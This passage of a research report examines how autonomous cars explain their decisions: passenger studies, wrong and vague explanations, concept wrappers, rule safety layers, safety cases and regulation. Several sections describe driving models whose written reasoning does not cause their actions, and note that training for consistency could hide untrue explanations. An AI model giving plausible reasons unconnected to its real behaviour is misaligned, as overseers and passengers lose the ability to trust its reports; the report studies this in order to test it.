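The investigator asks why the car kept its speed instead of slowing. The program outputs the explanation that the belief `kerb_clear` satisfied Plan 2's guard and ruled out Plan 1. This accurately explains the decision, even though the belief was false. The investigator next asks where the belief came from, but the agent's log records only that it came from perception.

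To get further, the investigator needs the abstraction layer's count of hidden patches and the scan it used. If the count is zero but the scan shows a large object beside the kerb, the abstraction layer miscounted and the plans worked as written. A team could easily store the raw sensor data and the agent's decisions but forget to store the count.

The investigator can also replay the approach with `kerb_clear` removed. Plan 1 then runs, the car reaches the 10 m mark at 7.8 m/s, and it stops just short of the pedestrian. This is good evidence that the false belief led to the collision, provided the pedestrian would still have stepped out when the car was 10 m away. Unlike a passenger, an investigator needs this detail and may have weeks to study it.

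### How people rated explanations from agents

In one survey by Winikoff and colleagues, 109 people ranked five explanations of an agent's coffee choice. Two ranked above the rest. The first combined a general preference with beliefs, such as "This is the best possible coffee available; I had no money". The second gave no beliefs but compared the chosen coffee with the alternatives on quality and price. People preferred the first to the second in two of the three versions of the story. The general preference without beliefs came last in two versions. In a second survey, about a software assistant, including preferences was again most strongly associated with a high ranking. People did not favour explanations that added preparatory steps of the form "I did this so that I could do that". *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, by Winikoff and Sidorenko, also reports evidence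 that single-factor explanations are too short.

Rankings show which explanations people like to read, and Winikoff's 2026 study went further by including a group that received no explanation. It analysed responses from 104 people, who read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone in six scenarios. People given contrastive explanations trusted the systems more than people given full ones, with median trust ratings of 3.5 against 3.0 out of 5 for the robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone.

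Having an explanation was not clearly better than having none. In two scenarios, people who received a full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who received none. Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations put people off.

A short explanation can also work poorly if it contrasts an action with the wrong alternative. In one scenario, the contrastive explanation covered why the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it, but left out that the pancake was ready to flip. People preferred the full explanation, and Winikoff suggests that they had never expected the robot to toss the pancake. None of these surveys involved cars, so they are better evidence about how to word an explanation than about what a passenger needs on the road.

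### When should the car speak?

*When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026) put 41 people aged 19 to 30 in the passenger seat of a virtual-reality car. Each person experienced six kinds of event twice, sometimes while watching the road and sometimes while using a phone. Under one policy, a recorded voice explained every event immediately. Under the other, selective policy, the researchers chose in advance whether the voice would speak at once, wait 20 seconds or stay silent. When a pedestrian crossed, passengers were watching the road and the voice stayed silent under the selective policy.

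| Average rating, 1 to 7 | All events: always speak | All events: selective | Crossing: speak | Crossing: silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriateness | 4.50 | 5.09 | 4.66 | 4.46 |
| Interruption | 3.71 | 2.14 | 3.68 | 1.49 |
| Trust in the decision to speak or not | 4.95 | 4.96 | 5.29 | 4.63 |
| Usefulness | 4.51 | 3.71 | 4.71 | 2.39 |

Selective speech interrupted people much less without changing their average trust. But people found the communication far less useful when the car stayed silent at the crossing, even though they could see the pedestrian. Some said they wanted confirmation that the car had seen the pedestrian too. The differences in appropriateness and trust at the crossing were too small to be statistically reliable.

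The half-hidden crossing differs because the passenger sees the car slow down but sees no pedestrian. The closest match in the study may be a mild slowdown while the passenger watched a video. In that case, people rated silence more appropriate than speech (5.20 versus 3.68). A reasonable default would be to show the reason on the screen, leave the voice off, and answer aloud if the passenger asks. People who already trusted automated cars were more comfortable with selective speech, so nervous passengers should be able to turn the voice on.

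Deng et al. (2026), in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi*, interviewed 18 riders in China and took 22 rides themselves. One rider said their robotaxi met another at a turn and both stood still for ten or twenty minutes. The screen kept showing "there is a car ahead". This was true, but the rider could not learn from it that the cars were probably waiting for each other, or what anyone could do about it.

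On another ride, one of the researchers became frightened when the car drove abnormally slowly. The researcher could not see an emergency button but eventually found a phone icon on the screen and reached customer service. A remote safety driver stopped the car, but nobody explained what had happened, then or later.

Surprise may be a useful signal for when to offer an explanation. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, asked 33 people about a kitchen robot that behaved unexpectedly. Each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3. Explanations that gave the key circumstances scored 4.38 out of 5 for usefulness. Those that listed many of the robot's beliefs scored 3.88, and those that named only the action or the overall goal scored about 1.5 to 1.6. For a passenger, "can't see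 the whole kerb" would therefore be a much better message than "slowing down".

Wang and colleagues also wrote a program that keeps a list of the actions a user expects to follow one another. The robot explains any action that is not on the list, then adds it. A car using this method would explain its first slowdown at a hidden kerb and stay quiet at later ones. But it might also stay quiet when a broken scanner caused the same slowdown, so a car's list should also record the reason for each action.

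Earlier research supports this. Atakishiyev and colleagues describe a study by Haspiel and others in which drivers preferred to get an explanation before the car acted, and work by Koo and others suggesting that constant explanations overload drivers. Other studies found that people mainly want explanations in risky situations and near-crashes.

### What wrong explanations do

Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, showed 232 people short videos of a simulated car that always drove correctly. Each person watched nine situations three times, with a different explanation each time. One explanation was accurate, such as "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." Another gave the right action but the wrong reason, such as a cyclist instead of the pedestrian. The third got both wrong, such as announcing a merge to the right when the car was braking.

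| Average result | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort in relying on the car, 0 to 10 | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Preferred to rely on the car | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation, 0 to 10 | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving, 0 to 10 | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

The fall in confidence surprised the researchers because the driving was identical, but it may have been a sensible reaction. A car that announces a cyclist when a pedestrian is crossing may have misidentified the pedestrian, and a passenger cannot tell whether the mistake also affects the steering and brakes. The participants saw the same situation three times, which probably made the errors more obvious than they would be on a real ride. They were also young, with an average age of about 24.

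These errors were easy to notice, but a passenger at the half-hidden crossing could not check a false statement that the kerb was clear, and might find it reassuring.

Vague wording can hide errors as well. In *A Transparency Paradox?*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024) gave 39 people three rides of about four minutes each in a driving simulator. On one ride, the explanations used "road user" for every pedestrian and "traffic sign" for every traffic light, which was too vague to reveal any recognition errors. The other two rides had specific explanations. On the first, 1 of the 22 explanations was wrong, and on the second, 12 of 24 were. The car drove safely on all three rides.

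| Average rating, 1 to 7 | Vague | Specific, 1 of 22 wrong | Specific, 12 of 24 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling of safety | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Wish to take over | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |

The ride with frequent errors made people more anxious than either of the other two. The vague ride scored almost the same as the specific ride with one error, so the detailed results do not support the claim in the paper's summary that vague explanations made people feel less safe. This is a problem if a company judges explanations by passengers' comfort, because it could keep them calm by replacing "cyclist" with "road user" without fixing the faulty recognition software.

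### Trust, understanding and safe intervention

An explanation can have different effects on a person's trust, understanding and ability to intervene safely, and most of these experiments measured trust or something close to it. Hamid and colleagues asked about trust in the decision to speak, not trust in the driving. Winikoff asked people whether they felt they understood the system, and contrastive explanations raised that rating in only one of six scenarios.

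Evidence is mixed on whether contrastive explanations help people understand a self-driving car's decisions. According to Winikoff, a study by Omeiza and others found that they did not improve understanding significantly more than ordinary "why" explanations, though they did help people assign accountability for a collision or near miss. But *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, a review by Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze (2024), cites 2021 research by Omeiza and others in which "why not" explanations helped understanding the most.

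There is even less evidence about safe intervention. Kaufman and colleagues asked people whether they would prefer to take control, and Omeiza and colleagues asked whether they had felt like doing so, but nobody in either study could take over. A stronger wish to take over also does not indicate better judgement, because the car was driving correctly throughout and an intervention might have caused a crash.

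The earlier study by Koo and others did measure safety, in a simulator where people drove a partly automated car. As Kaufman and colleagues summarise it, people drove more safely when the car explained both what it was doing and why, but they preferred to hear only why. Choosing an explanation by drivers' preference would therefore have made the car less safe. The result applies mainly to drivers who share control with the car, since a robotaxi passenger can usually do little more than ask the car to stop or call for help.

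### Testing an explanation before passengers hear it

A team can test whether an explanation gives the real cause of a decision by changing that cause and replaying the decision. If the car reports that it slowed because it could not see the whole kerb, engineers add `kerb_clear` to the agent's beliefs and run the same plans again. If the explanation is correct, the car should keep its speed. Suppose instead that the car slowed because of a broken scanner but reported a van as the cause. When engineers remove the van and leave the scanner broken, the car still slows, so the explanation was wrong in that case.

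The team can test understanding by asking people to predict what the car will do in a changed situation. A passenger who has heard "slowing for a crossing" will probably expect the car to slow at every crossing, including those with an open view, where Plan 2 keeps it at the speed limit. The explanation "slowing because the car can't see the whole kerb" should lead to better predictions. The test should include situations the car handles badly, since a good explanation ought to lower people's trust there.

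Finally, the team should check that the person has time to act on the explanation. A sentence such as "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road" takes two or three seconds to speak, but the car covers the last 10 m in less than a second, so the car should brake first and explain afterwards. The rider in the stuck robotaxi had at least ten minutes, so a message that both cars were waiting, with a button to call support, could have helped.

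People outside the car need even shorter messages. According to Atakishiyev and colleagues, Waymo's cars have a roof display that signals to pedestrians in front and drivers behind that the car is yielding. At a half-hidden crossing with nobody in view, that signal would be false, and a driver behind who saw no pedestrian might learn to ignore it. A separate symbol for "view blocked" would be accurate, but the team would have to test whether drivers understand it quickly enough to avoid overtaking the car at the crossing.

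## When the decision-maker is a learned network

Methods for checking and explaining a BDI agent depend on parts that somebody wrote and named. At the half-hidden crossing, an engineer can find the guard that ruled out Plan 2, and a program can trace the decision back to the missing `kerb_clear` belief. An end-to-end driving model has no plans, guards or named beliefs, so if it slows beside the parked van, the log contains only camera images, a very large set of numbers and a path.

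### What the earlier methods lose

The speed-cap property that a model checker can prove for the agent refers to the belief `view_blocked`. A network has no such labelled belief, so engineers cannot write the property that way. They can still write a behavioural requirement that the car must not exceed 7.8 m/s while a parked vehicle hides part of the kerb, and testers can check this on a track. A proof, however, would have to cover every possible image of such a scene, and nobody can define that set exactly. Even at 100 by 100 pixels in black and white, there are 2^10,000 possible images, compared with at most 96 states for the five-plan agent.

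A learned network is also harder to repair. An engineer who finds a gap in the plan library can add a sixth plan and run the checker again. To repair a network, she adds recordings or changes the reward and trains the network further, which may alter how the car drives on streets unrelated to the fault.

### The case for learned drivers

Developers accept these losses because hand-written decision-makers, like the five plans for the crossing, fail in situations their writers did not foresee. A network trained on enough driving could learn to slow for a ball rolling out from behind the van, or for feet visible under it, without anyone writing a rule for either.

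Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, give the example of a fallen tree blocking the car's lane. A model with general knowledge from internet text and images could recognise the obstruction, detect that the next lane is clear, and infer that the broken centre line permits a lane change. To get the same result from written plans, somebody would have to foresee such obstructions and decide when the car may cross the line.

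Developers can also point out that human drivers have no readable guards, and that an examiner judges learners by watching them drive. They can cite Waymo's cars, which rely on a large learned model and have covered more than 200 million miles without a driver. If a car controlled by a learned network hits fewer people than one with readable guards, the person behind the van has good reason to prefer the learned network.

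This is a strong argument for using learned drivers, but evidence about how they handle rare hazards is less encouraging. Foutter and colleagues used an image generator to add fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists to 66 recorded driving scenes. The best of the four models chose a suitable path in 31.8% of cases. The models had never been trained on generated images, and none of them is the software in a commercial robotaxi, so the figure is a poor guide to road performance. Still, the result shows that learning from a lot of driving doesn't guarantee a sensible response to something new.

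### How values get into a network

Someone chooses what an imitation-trained network imitates, even though no one writes a penalty for delay into it. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2026) uses a planner trained on 80 hours of expert human driving. For each scene, the planner generates 146 possible paths, scores each one for how closely it resembles human driving, and picks the path with the highest score.

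Suppose the recordings contain 100 passes at half-hidden crossings, 80 of them at 11.2 m/s and 20 at 7 m/s. If nothing else distinguishes the scenes, a planner that picks the most human-like path will choose 11.2 m/s every time, and the 20 cautious passes will have no effect. A network trained to minimise the average squared error would instead choose about 10.4 m/s, which matches none of the recorded passes and, like 11.2 m/s, exceeds the 7.8 m/s cap.

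Many developers train further with rewards. Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, compare the rewards used for three driving models:

| Model | What the extra training rewarded |
|---|---|
| Alpamayo-1.5 | Good written reasoning, agreement between reasoning and path, closeness to the recorded path, few collisions, smoothness |
| RecogDrive | Few collisions, staying on the road, comfort |
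| OpenREAD | Correct answers to questions about driving, closeness to the recorded path |

Nothing in this list rewards a car for being able to stop for a person it cannot see. A car that passes the van at 11.2 m/s incurs a collision penalty only if someone steps out during training.

A VSD team can therefore apply the values hierarchy to the training process. Pedestrians could watch recorded passes and mark the ones they object to, and engineers could remove those recordings or give the slower passes more weight. The team could also add a penalty for exceeding the stopping-distance speed, though, as with any weighted cost, a large enough gain elsewhere could outweigh it. The team should record either choice in the Value Register, with the name of the person who made it.

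The network may not have learned what the team intended. If most of the slow passes it trained on involve white delivery vans, it may learn to slow for white vans but not for a hedge that hides just as much of the kerb. The team can use the register to record what it tried to teach, but it can only find out what the network learned by testing the trained car.

### Reading intentions from behaviour

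One way to explain an opaque driving system is to watch it and work out what it seems to be trying to do. *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (Montese, Gimenez-Abalos et al., 2025) does this with 830 recorded drives of about 20 seconds each from nuScenes, a public driving dataset. The method needs no access to the system's software, so its explanations are post hoc.

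The researchers first describe each half-second of driving with 11 features, such as speed, whether a crossing is near and whether a pedestrian is ahead. Each combination of features becomes a state in a graph, and the links between states record how often the car took each action and what happened next. They then define "desires" by hand. For example, the desire to let pedestrians cross applies when the car is moving near a crossing with a pedestrian in front, and the car fulfils it by braking or stopping.

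The car's intention to fulfil desire *d* from state *s* is the total probability of all routes through the graph that lead from *s* to fulfilment:

*I(d, s) = sum of the probabilities of all paths from s that fulfil d*

As an invented example, suppose the car brakes in 80% of cases once it is moving near a crossing with a pedestrian ahead. If that is the only route to fulfilment, the intention value in that state is 0.8. If a pedestrian appears in only 30% of cases after an earlier state, the earlier state's value is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. Montese and colleagues attribute an intention when the value reaches 0.5, so they would attribute one only in the later state.

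They report two figures for each desire. The attributed intention probability is the share of the time the car spends in states where they attribute the intention. The expected intention probability is how likely the car is to fulfil the desire once they have attributed the intention.

| Desire | Intention attributed | Expected fulfilment |
|---|---|---|
| Any desire | 75.7% | 92.0% |
| Any safe desire | 75.4% | 91.6% |
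| Any unsafe desire | 6.2% | 85.9% |
| Let pedestrians cross at a crossing | 1.0% | 83.6% |
| Ignore a stop sign | 3.2% | 90.2% |

Much of the impressive result in the top row comes from the desire to keep to the lane, the only desire that could be attributed often. A car can keep to its lane perfectly and still frighten pedestrians.

The 1.0% for pedestrians is a share of all driving, including long stretches with no crossing or pedestrian nearby, so it doesn't mean that the car ignored pedestrians the other 99% of the time. With about 33,000 half-second frames in total, it corresponds to under three minutes of driving. But the figure also leaves out any state where a pedestrian was at a crossing and the car was unlikely to brake. To judge how well the car treats pedestrians, a team would need to know how often the researchers attributed the intention when a pedestrian was there.

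The 16.4% of cases outside the 83.6% may not all be faults, because the car may have steered round someone, passed a person who was not in its lane, or followed a police officer's directions. Montese and colleagues suggest adding more detailed values for the pedestrian feature to separate such cases. Using the method, they did find one real fault. An intention to change lanes appeared later in the graph than in the video, which they traced to a lane divider missing from the map.

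Explanations of single decisions can be badly wrong. In one scene, another car cut in and the observed car braked. The program's explanation for braking was that it furthered a lane change to the left, with a 0.2 probability of raising that intention by 0.008. The researchers had not defined a desire to avoid obstacles, so the program could not give the obvious reason. The graph is also built only from behaviour, so it would be identical for a BDI agent and a neural network that drove the same way for different reasons.

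### Translating internal states into concepts

Kenny and colleagues, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the self-driving car company Motional, built a concept-wrapper network by replacing the final, path-scoring layer of Motional's planner with two new layers. The first assigns probabilities to concepts such as "close to cyclist" or "approaching stopped vehicle". The second calculates each path's score from those probabilities alone. Training keeps the rest of the network fixed and teaches the new layers both to recognise labelled situations and to choose the path that the original planner would have chosen.

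Because the final scores depend only on the concepts, Kenny and colleagues call the explanations causally faithful. In simulation, the change altered the original planner's driving results by less than 1% on every measure.

They then put the system in a real car on a private track, with a safety driver. The car repeatedly stopped beside a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. The display showed the probability of "approaching stopped vehicle" peaking just before each stop, although no vehicle was there. When the researchers removed the cone, the car stopped in the same place, with a similar rise in that probability, so the driver's plausible explanation was wrong. The network's concept misdescribed the street but was still useful for explaining the stops, much like the false `kerb_clear` belief in the collision investigation.

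In another test, the car stopped safely for a cyclist every time, but the probability of "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver noticed and began switching on self-driving at lower speeds. Later analysis showed that the planner had never been set up to receive information about cyclists and had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist. A separate backup system had braked each time. An observer who judged the planner by the car's behaviour would have concluded that it gave way to cyclists.

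The third case provides weaker evidence. The car stopped near parked vehicles beside a passenger pick-up zone. The driver blamed the zone, while the display showed "close to another vehicle". The car moved off once the driver had repositioned it further from the parked vehicles, which supports the displayed explanation. But this test used a version of the network in which the concept layer ran alongside the original scoring layer, so the concepts played no part in choosing the path, and the design did not guarantee that the explanation was correct.

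On average, the concept classifier found 77% of the situations it should have, but only 23% of its positive reports were correct. Kenny and colleagues argue that poor accuracy can be informative because it may show what the planner has failed to learn, as with the cyclist. This is reasonable for an engineer looking for faults, but a passenger who sees "close to pedestrian" on the screen and finds no pedestrian most of the time will probably stop reading it.

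Some concepts also explain very little. The best reported result was for "slow", which means only that the car is travelling at 1 to 2 m/s. If that concept determines the choice of path, the explanation is only that the car slowed because slowing suited the situation.

In an online study of 99 people, those who saw the concepts understood surprising events better than those who saw only speed and steering. The advantage was about 1.3 standard deviations for questions about what the car had detected, 1.0 for why it acted, and 0.6 for what it would do next. Seeing the concepts did not help significantly with unsurprising events. The videos came from public roads in Las Vegas, where a human drove while the network ran in the background. The researchers picked moments when the driving resembled the planner's behaviour on the track. The study therefore shows that people can learn from the concepts,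 but not that the concepts caused the braking in those videos.

### Driving models that write out their reasons

A vision-language-action model takes in camera images, generates a description of the scene and reasons for a manoeuvre, and then produces a path. The text may not influence the path, because the model could produce the two separately from the same images. A sentence such as "slowing because the van hides the kerb" can therefore seem to be exactly the explanation a passenger needs, even if it played no part in the car's slowing.

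Song and colleagues tested this by training models with and without written reasoning. They found that planning could remain good without the reasoning and described the text as a by-product. However, comparing differently trained models does not show whether a particular model uses the text it writes. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) therefore kept each model and scene the same and edited the text before the model produced its path. They deleted the text, replaced it with meaningless filler, or changed the decision in it, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right". They subtracted the effect of a paraphrase so that a change of wording alone would not count.

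This table gives each shift in the car's path as a percentage of the shift caused by blanking out the cameras. The last column shows how often the path ended on the side given in the unedited text.

| Model | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Path ended on the stated side |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORION | 7% | About 0% | Too few cases |
| AutoVLA | 26% | 10% | 66 of 74 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 15% | 59 of 121 |
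| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.2% | 19% | 71 of 155 |

AutoVLA's text usually matched its path, but changing the text had only a modest effect on the path. This would be expected if something else, such as the navigation instruction to turn left, largely determined both. Nvidia's Alpamayo-1.5 responded more to changes in meaning, but its stated direction predicted its path no better than chance. That result may slightly understate how well the two agree, because a car that nudges right on a road bending left can still end up further left.

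Manalu and colleagues also edited the scene to remove an object that the model had given as its reason, along with the object's shadows and reflections, and then reran the model. The new text never mentioned the missing object, which is encouraging, but the new path did not always match the new text.

Chembu and colleagues ran a smaller test on a scene that resembles the crossing, in which a car accelerates through a green light. They replaced the model's reasons with five others, including that a pedestrian was approaching the crossing and that the light had turned red. With the cameras on, neither Alpamayo-1.5 nor OpenREAD changed its path noticeably. For Alpamayo-1.5, this is a stronger negative result than Manalu and colleagues found, but it comes from one scene and theirs from 349 driving events. Together, the results suggest that the text has some influence on this model's path and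 that the images have much more.

Developers can train models to be more consistent. Foutter and colleagues built a program called Pinocchio that checks five links, including whether the description fits the scene, whether the reason fits the description, and whether the path fits the reason. They then trained a model using the program's results as a reward. All five links held in 61.4% of that model's outputs, compared with 43.4% for a model rewarded only for an accurate path, but the average path error was about 4% higher.

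In the scenes with generated hazards, text and path both responded properly in 7.6% of cases, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5. The ratio is 1.6, but it is based on only 66 scenes, with about five successes against three. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that consistency does not prove causation. A model could write a consistent explanation every time and still calculate its path without using the text. Rewarding consistency might even make an untrue explanation harder to spot, because the obvious mismatches would disappear.

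### Rules and safety layers around the network

A team can also leave the network unexplained and check its proposed paths against written rules, as Waymo's onboard layer does.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017, is a well-known set of such rules. It defines a safe following distance by assuming that the car ahead brakes as hard as it reasonably can, while the car behind reacts late and brakes more gently:

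*d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)*

Here *v* and *u* are the speeds of the rear and front cars, *ρ* is the reaction time, *a* is the rear car's maximum acceleration before it reacts, *b* is its minimum braking rate afterward, and *B* is the front car's maximum braking rate. With both cars at 11.2 m/s, a reaction time of 0.5 s, and values of 2, 5 and 8 m/s² for *a*, *b* and *B*, the safe gap is 12.9 m.

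If the car keeps this gap and the assumptions hold, it is guaranteed not to run into the car ahead, whatever the network proposes. If the car ahead can brake at 10 m/s², the gap needs to be 14.5 m and the guarantee fails. Each number is a value judgement, like those in the stopping-distance equation, because somebody has to decide how much bad behaviour by others the car should allow for.

RSS also requires the car to allow for road users who might emerge from hidden areas at a reasonable speed. At the crossing, this leads to a speed cap like the 7.8 m/s one, but one that also assumes how fast a pedestrian might step out, so the guarantee does not cover a child who runs faster than assumed.

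Machine-readable traffic law can work in the same way. Under the UK Highway Code, drivers should choose a speed at which they can stop well within the distance they can see to be clear. A program can apply this rule once someone has set a numerical value for "well within". RoTRA, the Highway Code program, relies on the car's own reports, so a layer around a pure end-to-end model would need separate perception, as Zoox's collision check has. If the separate perception also fails to detect that the view is blocked, the program never applies the rule.

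In *Lab2Car*, Heim, Suárez-Ruiz and colleagues (2024) describe a wrapper that turns a rough path from any planner into one that is safe, comfortable and physically possible for the car. They used it to run a learned planner and a conventional one on cars in Las Vegas, and Kenny and colleagues used it for their track tests. Such a wrapper makes it much safer to try out an unproven network. But the network no longer determines the car's movement alone, so an explanation of the network may not fully explain what the car does. For example, the braking for the cyclist came from another safety system.

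### Which remedy could show that the blocked view was the reason?

Suppose a car controlled by a learned network slows from 11.2 to 7 m/s as it nears the van, and an investigator wants to know whether the hidden kerb was the reason. The first two remedies, as published, provide no way to express that reason.

| Remedy | What the investigator would learn | Could it identify the blocked view? |
|---|---|---|
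| Policy graph | The car often brakes near crossings | No. It has no feature for a hidden kerb, and it ignores parked vehicles |
| Concept wrapper | The probabilities of "slow", "close to pedestrian" and other concepts | No. A "view blocked" concept would have to be added and tested |
| Written reasoning | Perhaps "the van hides the kerb" | Only if other tests show that this caused the path |
| Rule layer | The hidden area, the cap, and the network's proposed speed | Yes, if the layer lowered the speed |

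The rule layer gives the best answer, but only when it has intervened. If the network proposed 11.2 m/s and the layer reduced it to the cap of 7.8 m/s, the log contains a complete reason. In this case the car slowed to 7 m/s, which is below the cap, so the network probably chose that speed itself. The layer would have approved the path without logging the network's reason.

Adding the missing feature to a policy graph would show whether the car tends to slow when the kerb is hidden, but vans that hide kerbs also narrow the road, so the car may be slowing for that reason. A "view blocked" concept would be more informative, since it would feed directly into the choice of path. Engineers could set its probability to zero and see whether the car still slowed. They would first need thousands of labelled examples and a far better rate of correct reports than 23%.

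The investigator can also test the network directly by editing the scene, as Manalu and colleagues did. Removing the van is not enough, because the car might have slowed for the van as an obstacle. The edited approaches below separate three possible reasons for slowing. Each column shows what the car should do if that reason is correct.

| Edited scene | Blocked view | Van as an obstacle | The crossing itself |
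|---|---|---|---|
| Van just before the crossing | Slow | Slow | Slow |
| Van moved past the crossing, kerb visible | Keep speed | Slow | Slow |
| No van | Keep speed | Keep speed | Slow |
| No van, but a hedge hides the kerb | Slow | Keep speed | Slow |

This test works on any network that engineers can run on edited recordings, even if they cannot read the network's beliefs. They should switch off the rule layer first, or they may test the cap instead of the network. They should also repeat the test at dozens of crossings and vary the van's colour and size, in case the network has learned to slow for delivery vans.

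## Judging whether the finished vehicle serves the values it was designed for

Someone who did not design the car should judge whether it is ready before it drives a paying passenger past the half-hidden crossing. This assessor may work for a regulator, an insurer or another department of the company. The design team can provide interviews, requirements, proofs, test results and sample explanations, and the assessor has to work out whether they all concern the same car and the same values.

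### One row from value to road

A trace table follows each value through every stage of the work. For a car with a BDI agent, the row for the crossing might look like this:

| Value | Norm | Requirement | Software | Proof or test | Explanation | Measure on the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety: nobody has to face a serious risk | The car can stop for a person who comes into view at least 10 m ahead | At most 7.8 m/s from 10 m before a marked crossing until the sensors see the whole kerb | Plan 1, and the code that adds `kerb_clear` | Model checking of the plans; track tests; count of false `kerb_clear` reports | "Slowing because the car can't see the whole kerb" | Speed on each pass, hard braking, pedestrians' complaints |

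An empty cell gives the assessor something specific to ask about:

| Empty cell | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| Value or norm | Nobody can say whom the limit protects, or whether a new sensor would justify changing it |
| Requirement | The company has a good intention that no car could ever fail |
| Software | Nobody knows which part of the car has to comply |
| Proof or test | The team assumes that the software works as designed |
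| Explanation | After a crash, investigators will know what the car did but not why |
| Measure on the road | Pedestrians may be worse off without anyone at the company noticing |

A complete row can still be faulty if one cell covers less than the cell before it. In this row, the norm applies wherever a person comes into view, but the requirement applies only at marked crossings. It therefore does not cover a child who steps out between stopped cars halfway down the street. The assessor can find such gaps by comparing each cell with the one before it and checking whether it leaves anyone out.

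If the car uses a learned network, the team would list the network and any rule layer around it in the software cell. A proof would probably cover only the rule layer, and the team would need tests with edited scenes to support the explanation.

### The safety case

A safety case is meant to show that there is enough evidence, since a trace table shows only that the evidence is connected. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley, describes a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to put on the market. The company makes a broad claim, divides it into smaller claims that would together establish it, and gives evidence for each.

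For the crossing, the broad claim might be that the car does not expose people there to unreasonable risk. It could rest on four smaller claims:

1. The perception software reliably reports a hidden kerb. The evidence is a comparison of its reports with scenes that people have labelled.
2. The agent orders the lower speed whenever it lacks a clear view. The evidence is a model-checking result.
3. The car slows down in time. The evidence comes from track tests on wet and dry surfaces.
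4. People rarely step out when the car is closer than 10 m. The evidence comes from watching the street.

The assessor should try to disprove each claim. Suppose the company says that its perception software misses fewer than one hidden kerb in 1,000, and offers 200 perfect test runs as evidence. Software that missed exactly one in 1,000 would pass all 200 runs about 82% of the time, so the result is weak evidence. To be 95% confident in the claim, testers would need about 3,000 varied scenes without a miss.

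The fourth claim includes a value judgement, because someone has to decide how rare is rare enough. The company also chooses which claims to make. This case has no claim about the driver behind or about frightening people, and an assessor who checked only the evidence supplied would not notice these omissions.

### What regulators ask for

As of December 2026, regulators mostly judge how a car behaves. They show much less interest in why it made a particular decision:

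| Rules | Tests of behaviour | Explanation of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Yes, in set scenarios and on roads | Not the focus of approval |
| UN rules adopted in June 2026 | Yes, in simulation, on tracks and on roads | The manufacturer argues that the system as a whole is safe |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 and draft safety principles | Yes, before authorisation | The draft leaves explainability to other rules |
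| US federal rules | No approval test before launch | After an incident, if investigators ask |
| US state rules | Mainly through permits and traffic law, which vary | Not directly |

The UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted global rules for fully autonomous vehicles on 24 June, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of a regulation for approving vehicles, which the British government expected to take effect in early 2027, and a technical regulation that countries can incorporate into their own law. Under the technical regulation, manufacturers must have a safety management system, carry out three kinds of testing, produce a safety case, and monitor vehicles after launch, according to *ADS* (2026), an entry in GlobalAutoRegs' database of vehicle regulations. GlobalAutoRegs also records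 that Japan's representative told the forum the drafts relied more on management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

The draft technical regulation also required cars to record safety-relevant data, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. These data help an investigator explain a car's decision only if they include the reasons for it.

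The EU has its own regulation for approving automated driving systems. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, another law firm's briefing, describes the EU's approach as technology-neutral. So in principle, a BDI agent and an end-to-end model face the same behavioural tests, and building the one that is easier to inspect gives a company no advantage at approval.

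In Britain, the 2024 Act requires a statement of safety principles meant to ensure that authorised cars are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that roads are safer with the cars than without them. The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation published in June, sets out ten draft principles. BIBA (2026), a trade body for insurance brokers, expects the final statement to go before Parliament in 2027.

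Three of the draft principles are directly relevant to the crossing. Under Principle 3, cars should predict existing hazards and potential ones, which would include a person the sensors cannot detect. Under Principle 6, on safety for all, they should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". Under Principle 7, they should interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk, and be considerate around children, older adults and disabled people, among others.

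These are norms in van de Poel's sense, and an assessor could not yet pass or fail a car on them. Clinch and Chamberlayne, lawyers at the firm Stewarts, say that "be considerate around" sounds weaker than the careful and competent standard it is supposed to support. They also want a duty to take active steps to minimise risk, whereas the draft only requires cars to "seek to" do so. Stronger verbs would help, but somebody would still have to translate "considerate" into a speed, a distance from the pedestrian and a waiting time for someone who crosses slowly.

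Principle 10 could affect how companies train driving models. If a company uses human driving data to show that a car is safe, the data should represent unimpaired, undistracted drivers who obey traffic rules. Removing drunk drivers from the recordings would be fairly uncontroversial. But many sober, attentive people drive past half-hidden crossings at the speed limit, and their driving would stay in the data unless the assessor counted the Highway Code's advice on stopping distances as a rule.

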